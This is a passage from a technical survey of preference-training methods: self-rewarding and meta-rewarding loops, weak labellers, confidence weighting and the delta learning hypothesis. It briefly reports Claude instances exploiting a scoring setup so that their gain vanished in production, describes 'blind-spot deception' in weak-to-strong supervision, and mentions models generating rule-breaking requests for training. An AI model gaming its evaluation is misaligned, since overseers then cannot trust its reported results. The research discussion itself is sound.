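In some newer methods, people write the rules but don't label any data. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) extend the constitutional approach in *Specalign* from 16 short principles to the long specifications that companies write for how their models should behave. They split OpenAI's specification into individual rules and draw sets of 8 to 13. For each set, one model writes requests meant to make another model break a rule. When a request succeeds, the answer that broke the rule becomes the rejected answer.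 The model being trained then answers the same request with the rules in its prompt, and this becomes the chosen answer.

Training on 277 to 720 such pairs per set of rules, plus some ordinary SFT data, raised average compliance from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.83 to 0.92 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and from 0.89 to 0.93 for Qwen3-8B. The student itself writes the chosen answers with the rules in its prompt, and training teaches it to answer that way without them.

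## A model that ranks its own answers: Self-Rewarding Language Models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a model writes answers, scores them, trains on the resulting preference pairs and then repeats the process with its new weights. The labeller therefore changes as the student trains, whereas Lee and colleagues kept the labeller fixed even when it started as the same model as the student. If training also makes the model a better judge, each round has better labels than the last.

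### The training loop

The team, from Meta and New York University, started with Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model without chat training. They used SFT to train it on seed data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The seed data consists of 3,200 human-written answers to prompts and 1,630 examples of judging answers. Open Assistant has human rankings but no written judgments, so the team had a version of the student trained only on the human-written answers write reasons and scores. They kept the judgments whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as the volunteers had.

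Each round then runs as follows:

1. A chat model writes new prompts, with a few existing ones as examples.
2. The student writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The student scores each answer from 0 to 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the average counts.
4. The answer with the highest average becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest becomes the rejected one. If all four tie, the prompt drops out.
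5. DPO trains the student on these pairs.

For example, if the four averages are 3, 3.67, 4 and 4.33, the answers that scored 4.33 and 3 form the pair and the other two go unused.

The wording of the judging prompt strongly affected the student's agreement with people. Before the student had seen any judging examples, it ordered pairs of answers as people did 65.1% of the time with the point-by-point prompt, but only 26.6% of the time with an older prompt that described the five grades as alternatives.

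Yuan and colleagues ran two rounds of DPO. "GSM8K" in the table is a set of school mathematics problems.

| | After SFT | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs used in the round | – | 3,964 | 6,942 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
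| MT-Bench: mathematics, coding, reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other categories | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The final win rate was higher than the 15.76% scored by GPT-4's June 2023 version. But the answers had more than doubled in length, and these win rates are not adjusted for length. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, human raters also preferred the later versions, though the raters were the paper's authors.

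The student's judging improved much less than its win rate. The judging examples in the seed data had raised agreement with human rankings by 13.6 points, from 65.1% to 78.7%, while the two rounds of DPO added only 3.0 points. Those rounds contained no judging examples, so Yuan and colleagues suggest that the student became a slightly better judge because it followed instructions better in general.

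The student did not improve on AlpacaEval's math and logic prompts, and its GSM8K score fell. The researchers infer that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. They also note that few seed prompts involved reasoning.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* also tests training without the rejected answers. The student learned to imitate 11,254 of its own answers that had received a perfect score. It then won 29% of comparisons with the plain SFT model and lost 30%, so imitation alone didn't improve it. As with Zephyr, the improvement came from the contrast between better and worse answers.

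### Help from outside the loop

No stronger model wrote the answers or ranked them, so the method comes close to self-improvement. It still had help from three outside sources.

The first was the human seed data. When the team left out the judging examples, the student's scores bunched around 4, and most prompts gave no usable pair. The two rounds then had only 541 and 429 pairs, and the student improved much less.

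Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had trained with human feedback, wrote the new prompts. The student could probably have written them itself. In a small check, it wrote usable prompts in all 30 cases, although its later versions sometimes added an answer after the prompt.

Claude 2, an Anthropic model, helped decide when to stop training. The team saved a copy of the student every 200 steps, and Claude 2 compared each copy's answers to 253 prompts with those of the previous copy. These comparisons provide far less information than thousands of labels, but they protect against over-training, which a student that judges only itself may fail to detect.

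### Why a model can judge better than it writes

A model writes an answer one token at a time and cannot go back to change a poor opening. When it judges an answer, it reads the finished text using a list of criteria and can give reasons before scoring it. It can also score the same answer several times and average the scores, which reduces random error.

The judge's task is also easier because it only has to find differences among answers that the student has already written. Suppose their quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. The best of four answers then lies on average $1.03s$ above the mean, and the worst lies $1.03s$ below it. If the judge's scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with true quality, and the two follow a joint bell curve, the average quality gap in the pairs it picks is

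$$2.06\,\rho\,s$$

A perfect judge would achieve a gap of $2.06s$. The student's final rank correlation with human rankings was only 0.349, but a correlation of 0.35 still gives a gap of about $0.72s$. Many pairs would be in the wrong order, but the chosen answers would be clearly better on average.

The same selection also picks out the judge's mistakes. The score of an answer can be written as

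$$\text{score}(y) = q(y) + e(y)$$

where $q$ is its true quality and $e$ is the judge's error. Picking the highest score favours answers that the judge overrates, and picking the lowest favours answers that it underrates. DPO then trains the student towards whatever causes a high $e$ as well as a high $q$. If the judge has a weakness for long answers, the student will write longer ones, and the next round starts from there.

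When one model both writes and judges the answers, it is also likely to make the same mistakes in both roles. Suppose a student model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Three of its four answers name Sydney and one names Canberra. When it judges them, it relies on the same error and gives the correct answer a lower score, so DPO makes the mistake more frequent. Scoring each answer a hundred times would not help, because the same error would affect every score. A separate judge also makes mistakes, but it is less likely to make the same ones.

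### Training the judge: Meta-Rewarding

Yuan and colleagues train the student as a judge only in the SFT stage, and the rounds of DPO train it only to write. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* that progress soon stalls if the judge does not improve as well. They therefore added a third role for the student, as a "meta-judge" that compares its own judgments.

For each prompt, the student writes seven answers and judges each of them 11 times. The average scores determine the pairs of answers, much as before, but with a correction for length. Answers with scores at or near the highest count as equally good. The shortest of these is the chosen answer, and the longest of those with scores at or near the lowest is the rejected answer.

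To train the judge, the team takes the answer whose 11 scores vary most. The meta-judge compares the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and the team uses the results to calculate an Elo rating for each judgment. The highest-rated and lowest-rated judgments form a preference pair, and DPO trains the student on these pairs as well as the pairs of answers.

The student was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which starts with a length-controlled win rate of 22.9% on AlpacaEval 2. SFT on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples raised this to 25.5%. Four rounds of Meta-Rewarding then raised it to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for ordinary self-rewarding with the same length correction, so most of the gain did not depend on the meta-judge. On Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding finished at 29.1% and ordinary self-rewarding at 27.3%, a difference within the margin of error. In mathematics the student again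 improved only slightly.

Better judging explains only part of the lead. Before the last round, the Meta-Rewarding student's choices agreed with GPT-4's 63.4% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the ordinary self-rewarding student. After that round, the two were nearly equal, at 64.5% and 64.4%.

The meta-judge quickly developed biases. It chose the judgment with the higher score in 63% of comparisons in the first round and 97.7% in the second. The judge learned from this preference to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones. The meta-judge also increasingly favoured whichever judgment came first. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and report that this position bias hindered further improvement in the third. Their preprint, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024),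 adds that the meta-judge preferred longer judgments, so the team had to filter out pairs in which the winning judgment was too long.

### Two judges inside one model

A student model already trained with DPO can rank new answers without a judging prompt. Each answer's log-ratio can serve as its reward, so answers rank higher the more DPO has raised their probability.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, applied this to Zephyr-7B and a similar model based on Llama 3 8B. Each model generated 16 answers per prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest log-ratios became the chosen and rejected answers in a pair. At first, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, so the team subtracted a length penalty, set to make the average lengths about equal. They also mixed in pairs from UltraFeedback,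 on which both models had originally been trained.

After two rounds, Zephyr's length-controlled win rate rose from 12.7% to 20.7%, and the Llama model's from 18.2% to 27.6%. When the models judged their answers through a prompt instead, they reached only 14.1% and 21.8%. The log-ratios agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model built from the same starting model and data.

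This method still depends on a stronger model, however. GPT-4 had labelled UltraFeedback, so the log-ratios extend GPT-4's preferences to new answers. The useful signal from those preferences also seems to run out, as Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, checked whether a student's two ways of ranking answers agree. In Mistral 7B during ordinary self-rewarding, the judging prompt and the log-ratios disagreed on about half of all pairs, as often as if one of the rankings had been random. The prompted judge may have been little better than chance, since its accuracy on a standard test of reward models was only about 50%. For the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, it was about 60%.

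Ordinary self-rewarding therefore did little for either model. The instruction-tuned model's raw win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4% over three rounds, but its answers nearly doubled in length, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7%, then fell to 24.0%. Yuan and colleagues' much larger student may have been a good enough judge for the loop to work, but this is uncertain without length-controlled figures for it.

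Zhou and colleagues then added a loss that reduces disagreement between the two rankings, and they ran DPO only on pairs where both agreed. The length-controlled rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9% for the basic model and from 22.1% to 35.0% for the instruction-tuned one. With a strong external reward model, the basic model reached only 15.9%. The two rankings can agree and still be wrong, because both come from the same weights and can share an error. But in the reward-model test, the pairs on which they agreed had more accurate labels.

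### Judging mathematics step by step

A single score from 0 to 5 is a poor measure of a long mathematical solution, which may go wrong in one line or reach the right result through a faulty argument. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the student judge individual steps instead. At each point in a solution, the student proposes six next steps and compares them two at a time. The steps with the most and fewest wins form a preference pair, and the solution continues from the winner. If all six tie, the procedure goes back one step.

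The team used two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, an open model specialized in mathematics. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| | Pretrained | After SFT | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, whole answers | 36.1% | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| 7 billion parameters, steps | 36.1% | 51.3% | 55.7% |
| 72 billion parameters, whole answers | 48.6% | 57.1% | 55.8% |
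| 72 billion parameters, steps | 48.6% | 55.9% | 60.6% |

Judging steps worked better for both model sizes, but about four-fifths of the larger model's average gain over the three rounds came from just eight problems. Two of the six benchmarks are competitions with 30 and 40 problems, and the larger model solved three more problems in one and five more in the other. On MATH, a much larger benchmark, it improved only from 75.6% to 76.6%, while the smaller model went from 69.5% to 73.3%.

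The method also relied on more outside help than Yuan and colleagues' did. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model on a public dataset of labelled solution steps and used it to find good and bad steps. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, then wrote the example judgments for the SFT stage and divided existing solutions into steps. For both model sizes, the SFT stage raised accuracy more than the self-rewarding rounds did.

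### Why progress stalls

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the stalling to the preference pairs. As a student improves, its worst answers improve along with its best, and its answers become less varied. The chosen and rejected answers therefore become more alike, which weakens DPO's training signal.

The argument starts from the gradient of the DPO loss, the direction in which training adjusts the weights. With $m$ for the margin, it is

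$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The first term in the brackets makes the chosen answer more likely and the second makes the rejected answer less likely. If the two answers are nearly the same, the terms nearly cancel. Wang and colleagues make this precise with the vectors $h_w$ and $h_l$ that represent the two answers inside the model. Under a smoothness assumption, they prove that

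$$\big\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big\rVert \le C\,\lVert h_w - h_l \rVert$$

for some finite $C$ that depends on the pair. As the distance between the vectors goes to zero, so does the gradient.

The theorem does not guarantee that the distance will go to zero, so the team measured it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary self-rewarding for four rounds and had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs. The quality gap between the paired answers shrank by a factor of nine, and their internal representations became more similar.

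Their remedy takes the two answers from different points in training. The rejected answer comes from the student before the first round, if that version's worst answer scores lower than the current student's worst. For the chosen answer, the team trains a temporary copy of the student one step ahead and uses the copy's best answer if it scores higher than the current student's best. Because each round now involves training twice, they compared two rounds of the new method with four of the old.

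| Llama 3.1 8B | Rounds | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0 | 8.7% | 6.3% |
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 4 | 19.9% | 8.8% |
| Rejected answers from the original model | 4 | 25.7% | 13.4% |
| The same, plus chosen answers from the copy | 2 | 27.9% | 14.6% |

Most of the improvement came from using worse rejected answers. This fits the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers drives the training. It fits less well with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the rejected answers makes little difference, although their experiments did not start from pairs whose answers had become almost identical.

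Wang and colleagues' word "collapse" is too strong for what they observed. Ordinary self-rewarding still raised the win rate in its fourth round, from 17.5% to 19.9%. A small gradient also doesn't necessarily stop training, because widely used optimizers such as Adam rescale it. The more practical problem may be that when two answers are almost equally good, the judge's errors determine which one becomes the chosen answer.

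A better judge would help with that. The team tried replacing the student's own scores with those of Auto-J, a separate judging model. With both the old and the new method, the 6-billion-parameter Auto-J did about as well as self-judging, and the 13-billion-parameter one did clearly better. The new method's advantage over the old one varied with the size of the student. Its length-controlled win rate was 8.0 points higher for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 3.1 points higher for the 70-billion-parameter version and almost the same for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

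### What the 2026 theory proves

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer mathematical guarantees for a simplified version of the loop. In it, the student does not read and score its answers. The reward for an answer is the log-probability that the student already gives it:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

where $t$ counts the rounds. Putting this reward into the closed form from which DPO starts shows what an ideal round of training would do:

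$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

Suppose there are three possible answers, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With $\beta = 1$, each round squares these and rescales them to add up to one. After one round they are about 66%, 24% and 11%, and after two, 87%, 11% and 2%. With more rounds, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 100% whether or not it is right, so if that answer was "Sydney", the student ends up answering "Sydney" almost every time.

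Success in the theorems means just this kind of certainty. They concern how often the student gives a high probability to its own likeliest answer, $y_t^*(x)$, and not how often that answer is correct or what people would prefer. The starting model's uncertainty enters through

$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

which is 100 if the likeliest answer to every prompt has a probability of 1%.

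The first theorem is about a single round with $n$ training examples. It proves that in some cases no self-rewarding algorithm can avoid a failure rate of roughly $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$, where failure means giving the likeliest answer a probability of one half or less. An uncertain model therefore needs a great many examples. The second theorem covers $T$ rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the likeliest answer still has a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

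$$\frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

The term $A$ stays the same however long training goes on, while $B_T$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition overcomes a poor start, and they see this as the reason why self-rewarding works. The result rests on four assumptions:

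- The family of models in training contains the ideal solution of each round.
- The likeliest answer has a probability of at least $c > 0$ for every prompt and in every round.
- It also leads the runner-up by at least $\gamma > 0$ in log-probability, again for every prompt and in every round.
- The penalty $\beta$ is small, at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The second and third assumptions concern the models that training will produce, so they assume some of the stability that the theorem is meant to explain. The second also undercuts the main conclusion. Because $c$ is the lowest confidence for any prompt in any round, including the start, $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The term that shrinks is therefore never larger than the term that stays, so for given constants, any number of further rounds can at most halve the bound.

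The bound is also too loose to be useful for answers of ordinary length. If a student's most likely answer to some prompt has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about $7 \times 10^{-10}$, and $c$ can be no larger than that. Ignoring $\gamma$ and $\delta$, the bound then falls below 100% only with more than a billion examples per round, but Yuan and colleagues used fewer than 7,000.

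## A 125-million-parameter model as the labeller

The self-rewarding experiments changed the source of the answers as well as the labeller that ranks them. Changing only the labeller is a cleaner test of how good it has to be. OpenAI researchers had already studied a related question because people may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small model in the role of the human supervisor. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find its ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

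$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak labeller}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak labeller}}$$

The PGR is 0.5 if the labeller's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 70% and the ceiling is 80%. A student that copied its labeller exactly would have a PGR of 0.

On 22 language-classification datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model has already learned much about such tasks in pretraining, so weak labels only have to bring that knowledge out. On the task closest to preference labelling, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, the students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. They also learned some of the labeller's mistakes, agreeing with its labels more often than those labels were correct.

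Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* revisited the problem in 2026, using a chat dataset, a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 in a week. Instances of Claude, working largely on their own, reached 0.97 after five more days. But according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, Anthropic also found that the Claude instances exploited the scoring in unexpected ways, and the gain disappeared in production.

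Burns and colleagues stopped at predicting preferences and did not train a chatbot on the weak labels. Tao and Li took that step.

### Replacing human labels with a small model's

Tao and Li used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful or harmless of two model-written answers. After filtering, it had about 100,000 training pairs, which they split into two parts. The labeller was OPT-125M, the smallest of a family of open models that Meta released in 2022. The procedure has three steps:

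1. The labeller learns from the human choices in one part of the data, through SFT on the chosen answers and then DPO on the pairs.
2. It ranks the pairs in the other part, where the human labels are hidden. The log-ratio from the labeller's own DPO training serves as the reward, and the answer with the higher reward becomes the chosen one.
3. The student goes through SFT on the answers that the labeller chose, then DPO on the labelled pairs.

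Chen and colleagues used the same kind of log-ratio to rank a student's own answers. Tao and Li took it from a separate model, 10 to 100 times smaller than their OPT students, which had 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained a copy of each student on the same pairs with the original human labels. They scored the students' answers with a reward model based on Mistral 7B and called this score the "gold reward".

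Students trained on OPT-125M's labels matched or beat those trained on human labels at all four OPT sizes. The table gives average gold rewards for two students, including results with two other small labellers.

| Source of the labels | OPT-1.3B as student | Mistral 7B as student |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.63 | 7.19 |
| OPT-125M | 4.84 | 7.90 |
| Pythia-160M | 4.87 | 8.01 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.55 | 7.27 |

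Before any of this training, OPT-1.3B scored about 2.2. The pattern also held for summaries of Reddit posts and for scores from two other reward models. Even a labeller trained on a sixteenth of the data produced a student that scored close to the one trained on human labels.

The safer reading is that weak and human labels tied, although Tao and Li say that weak labels can outperform human ones. When they repeated the OPT-1.3B experiment with five other random splits of the data, weak labels averaged 4.81 and human labels 4.67, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. The standard deviations were therefore about 0.35, more than twice the difference between the averages.

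GPT-4 also compared the two versions of five students on 100 prompts. The version trained on weak labels won close to 50% of the time for each student. With only 100 prompts, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so this test could miss a moderate advantage for either version. One of the five was Mistral 7B, for which the gold reward had shown a clear lead.

### Why GPT-4 did no better as a labeller

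Tao and Li next compared four labellers for the same student, OPT-1.3B. They trained OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama 3 8B on the human choices in the way described above. They gave the fourth labeller, GPT-4, only a prompt from Lee and colleagues. The three trained labellers produced students of nearly equal quality, and OPT-125M did somewhat better than GPT-4.

OPT-125M had learned from thousands of human choices in the same dataset, while GPT-4 had to apply a general idea of a good answer, so the result doesn't mean that OPT-125M is the better judge in general. Tao and Li describe it as a win for a task-specific model over one that relies on prompting. A fair test of the effect of model size would require giving GPT-4 the same training.

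The tie among the three trained labellers is better evidence that size matters little. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) found something similar with a different family of models in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. Their labeller agreed with human choices 62.5% of the time with 0.5 billion parameters and 65.7% with 7 billion. Noise in the human labels may explain why the larger model gained so little. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, and such inconsistency limits how well any labeller can predict human choices.

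### Where the labeller and people disagree

OPT-125M's labels matched the human ones on just 60.6% of pairs, when a coin toss would match 50%. They could still train a student well because most of the disagreements were over answers of similar quality. On pairs where the labeller and people agreed, the chosen answer's gold reward was on average 2.27 higher than the rejected one's. Where they disagreed, the labeller's choice was on average only 0.36 lower. The average quality gap in the whole dataset was therefore

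$$0.606 \times 2.27 - 0.394 \times 0.36 \approx 1.23$$

Human labels gave a gap of 1.52, so the gap with weak labels was about four-fifths as large. If the labeller had been wrong on a random 39.4% of pairs, the gap would have been only $(0.606 - 0.394) \times 1.52 \approx 0.32$. Tao and Li trained a student on human labels with that share flipped at random. It scored 3.91, compared with 4.84 for the student trained on OPT-125M's labels.

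GPT-4 also had trouble with the disputed pairs. Tao and Li asked it ten times per pair which answer was better, using 100 agreed pairs and 100 disputed ones. Its more frequent choice made up an average of 84% of its replies on the agreed pairs and 66% on the disputed ones, compared with an expected 62% if it had chosen at random.

This may reconcile the result with that of Burns and colleagues, who measured how well a student predicts individual human choices. Tao and Li consider this measure questionable when the choices are unreliable, so they measured the quality of the student's answers instead. A labeller that often errs on near-ties will score poorly on Burns and colleagues' measure, although its mistakes do little harm in training. Lee and colleagues had similarly found that less accurate reward models produced equally good students.

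Tao and Li go further and argue that a weak model can surpass human judgment. In pairs where the labeller and the crowdworkers disagreed, the labeller's choice had the higher gold reward 44.3% of the time. When a user asked which vegetables are healthiest, for instance, the labeller preferred an answer that named kale and broccoli, while the crowdworker preferred one that asked whether the user meant health benefits or nutrients. But choosing at random would find the better answer in half of such pairs, so by this measure the crowdworkers were right more often than the labeller. The 44.3% figure is evidence of noisy human labels, but it gives little reason to trust the labeller's judgment.

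Training OPT-1.3B on the disputed pairs alone, with the labeller's choices, still raised its score from 2.2 to 4.01, even though every label contradicted people's choices. Imitation may account for much of the gain, because the training began with imitation of the chosen answers, whose average gold reward was 5.17, far above the untrained student's typical score. On the full set of weak labels, leaving out the imitation step lowered the final score from 4.84 to 3.83.

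The same point limits the main result. Even the answers that people had rejected scored 4.23 on average, well above the untrained OPT-1.3B, so the student could learn a lot from the text itself. The other students were also old models, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. A student that already writes better answers than those in HH-RLHF would gain less from imitating them and depend more on the ranking. Tao and Li also evaluated the finished students with reward models and GPT-4 rather than human judges, and a reward model may share some of the labeller's biases.

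### Weighting pairs by the labeller's confidence

If a weak labeller errs mainly on near-ties, training can give those pairs less weight. Afzali and colleagues did this with confidence-weighted preference optimization. They also replaced the labeller's last layer with one that outputs a single score $s(x, y)$ and trained the labeller with the Bradley–Terry loss, like an ordinary reward model. These labellers agreed with human choices 64.8% of the time on average, compared with 54.9% for labellers built using Tao and Li's method, and took half as long to train.

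The difference between the two answers' scores gives the labeller's confidence, which multiplies the DPO loss:

$$C = 2\Big[\sigma\big(s(x, y_w) - s(x, y_l)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big], \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\,C \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)$$

The confidence runs from 0, when the scores are equal, to 1. A lead of 0.1 gives a weight of about 0.05, a lead of 1 gives 0.46, and a lead of 3 gives 0.91. A pair with a lead of 3 therefore counts about 18 times as much as a pair with a lead of 0.1.

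If $p$ is the probability that the label is right, then $C = 2p - 1$, the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong. At the start of DPO, weighting the loss by $C$ produces the same update as a soft label of the kind used in Constitutional AI. Later, the soft label stops pushing the answers apart once the margin reflects $p$, while the weighted loss keeps pushing them apart.

Afzali and colleagues score the finished student by the share of prompts on which a reward model rates its answer above that of its SFT version. On HH-RLHF, using a labeller trained on 20% of the human labels gave a score of 70.3%, compared with 69.7% for standard DPO on all the human labels. The 0.6-point lead is too small to show that this method is better, since each figure comes from a single training run. In the main experiments, the standard deviation of scores across parts of the test set was usually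 1 to 5 points.

They also ran comparisons with labellers trained on 30% of the human labels. OPT-125M labelled the pairs for OPT-1.3B, and Qwen2.5-0.5B labelled them for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Data | OPT: all human labels | OPT: weighted weak labels | Qwen: all human labels | Qwen: weighted weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 69.2% | 72.9% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Helpfulness | 70.2% | 72.7% | 58.5% | 70.8% |
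| Both | 71.9% | 69.9% | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Reddit summaries | 54.2% | 59.5% | 63.4% | 64.4% |

Weighted weak labels won seven of the eight comparisons, but the individual figures are unstable. For what appears to be the same OPT-1.3B student trained on human labels from HH-RLHF, the paper reports 64.4% in one place and 71.5% in another. That gap is larger than all but one of the differences in the table. Tests on larger students, with GPT-4 as the judge, provide some independent support. Qwen2.5-14B's average win rate over its SFT version was 83.1% when trained on weighted weak labels and 77.8% when trained on human labels for the same pairs.

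The advantage over human labels may come from the choice of pairs rather than from better labels. Standard DPO weights all human-labelled pairs equally, including near-ties and mistakes. In an earlier test, Afzali and colleagues kept only the 30% of pairs on which OPT-125M was most confident. The student's average score was 70.0%, compared with 66.7% when trained on all the weak labels and 65.7% with human labels. One would expect this gain from less data if the confident pairs had larger quality gaps. Applying the same weights to the human labels would separate the two explanations.

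### When confidence misleads

Afzali and colleagues call their confidence score "well-calibrated" because it lies between 0 and 1. Normally, a score is called calibrated only if it matches how often the labeller is right, so that about 80% of the labels given with 80% confidence are correct. A small model can assign very high confidence for no good reason. When a user wanted to get away with not paying taxes, the labeller chose "You can download it from your browser" over another irrelevant answer, with a confidence of 0.9999. That pair received almost the full weight, though the student could learn nothing useful from it.

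The labeller's confidence also cannot reveal bias in its training data. When harmlessness pairs made up 80% of those data instead of half, the student's helpfulness score fell by 3.1 points. In another test, the team deliberately mislabelled harmful answers as preferred. The new method reduced the effect of these labels but did not eliminate it. As their share rose from 5% to 20%, the student's harmlessness score fell from 69.3% to 65.1% with the new method and from 70.1% to 62.2% with Tao and Li's.

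If uncertain pairs get little weight, the student gets little guidance on them and may still form strong preferences about them. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a student was confidently wrong while its weak labeller was unsure. These cases made up 0.2% to 45.7% of the student's errors across eight combinations of dataset and training method. They call this "blind-spot deception", although their measure doesn't require any intent to deceive. The highest figure was on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, for a pair of models both trained with reinforcement learning. The experiments used only Llama models and did not test confidence weighting.

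The method failed when the student wrote the answers itself. Afzali and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student write new pairs of answers throughout training, while the weak labeller ranked them. The student scored 55.1% on HH-RLHF with confidence weights and 56.3% with Tao and Li's method. The same student scored 85.3% with another reward model of about 0.5 billion parameters, so the labeller's size was not the problem. Afzali and colleagues say the method failed because the student's new answers looked quite different from those in the original dataset, which their labeller had learned to compare.

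## Answers from a weak model paired with answers from a weaker one

Tao and Li kept the answers in an existing dataset and used a weaker labeller. In July 2025, Geng and colleagues instead took answers from two small models and used no labeller, counting the larger model's answer as the better one. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs did about as well as one trained on the original *Tulu 3* data, which GPT-4o had ranked.

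### The pilot experiment and the hypothesis

The idea came from an experiment with UltraFeedback. The team removed all answers from models that scored near or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. This excluded GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and left Vicuna-33B as the best remaining model. The team then used the remaining pairs to train two newer Llama models that were better than any of the models whose answers were left.

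Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen answers lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, but DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama, SFT lowered the score from 57.8 to 54.0 and DPO raised it to 59.0. GPT-4 had ranked these answers, so the experiment still depended on a strong judge.

The delta learning hypothesis generalizes from this result. Let $\mu(x, y)$ be the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The hypothesis says that there are natural preference pairs, with $\mu(x, y_w) > \mu(x, y_l)$, that meet two conditions:

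- **Low absolute quality:** the chosen answer is no better than what the student can already write, so SFT on it hurts or at best does not help.
- **Extrapolated gain:** preference training on the pair makes the student better than the chosen answer.

The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, so a few clear examples would confirm it. In practice, how common they are and how to find them matter more.

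Geng and colleagues cite earlier work that came close to this idea. Some of it trained models on pairs of wrong answers, one less wrong than the other. In *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used the change that preference training had made in a small model to train a larger one. This raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's win rate on Arena-Hard from 39.7% to 49.6%.

### From 6 bold headings to 81

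Geng and colleagues tested the hypothesis using a quality they could count, the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average when asked to include some. The team trained it on answers with fixed numbers of headings.

| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Headings after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 headings | – | 24.6 |
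| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 headings | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings reduced the number of headings, as expected. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised the number to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading, although no answer in those pairs had more than three. The student had learned to use more headings, and nothing in the pairs indicated where to stop. This is useful if the answers differ in real quality, but it could be harmful if they differ in length or style.

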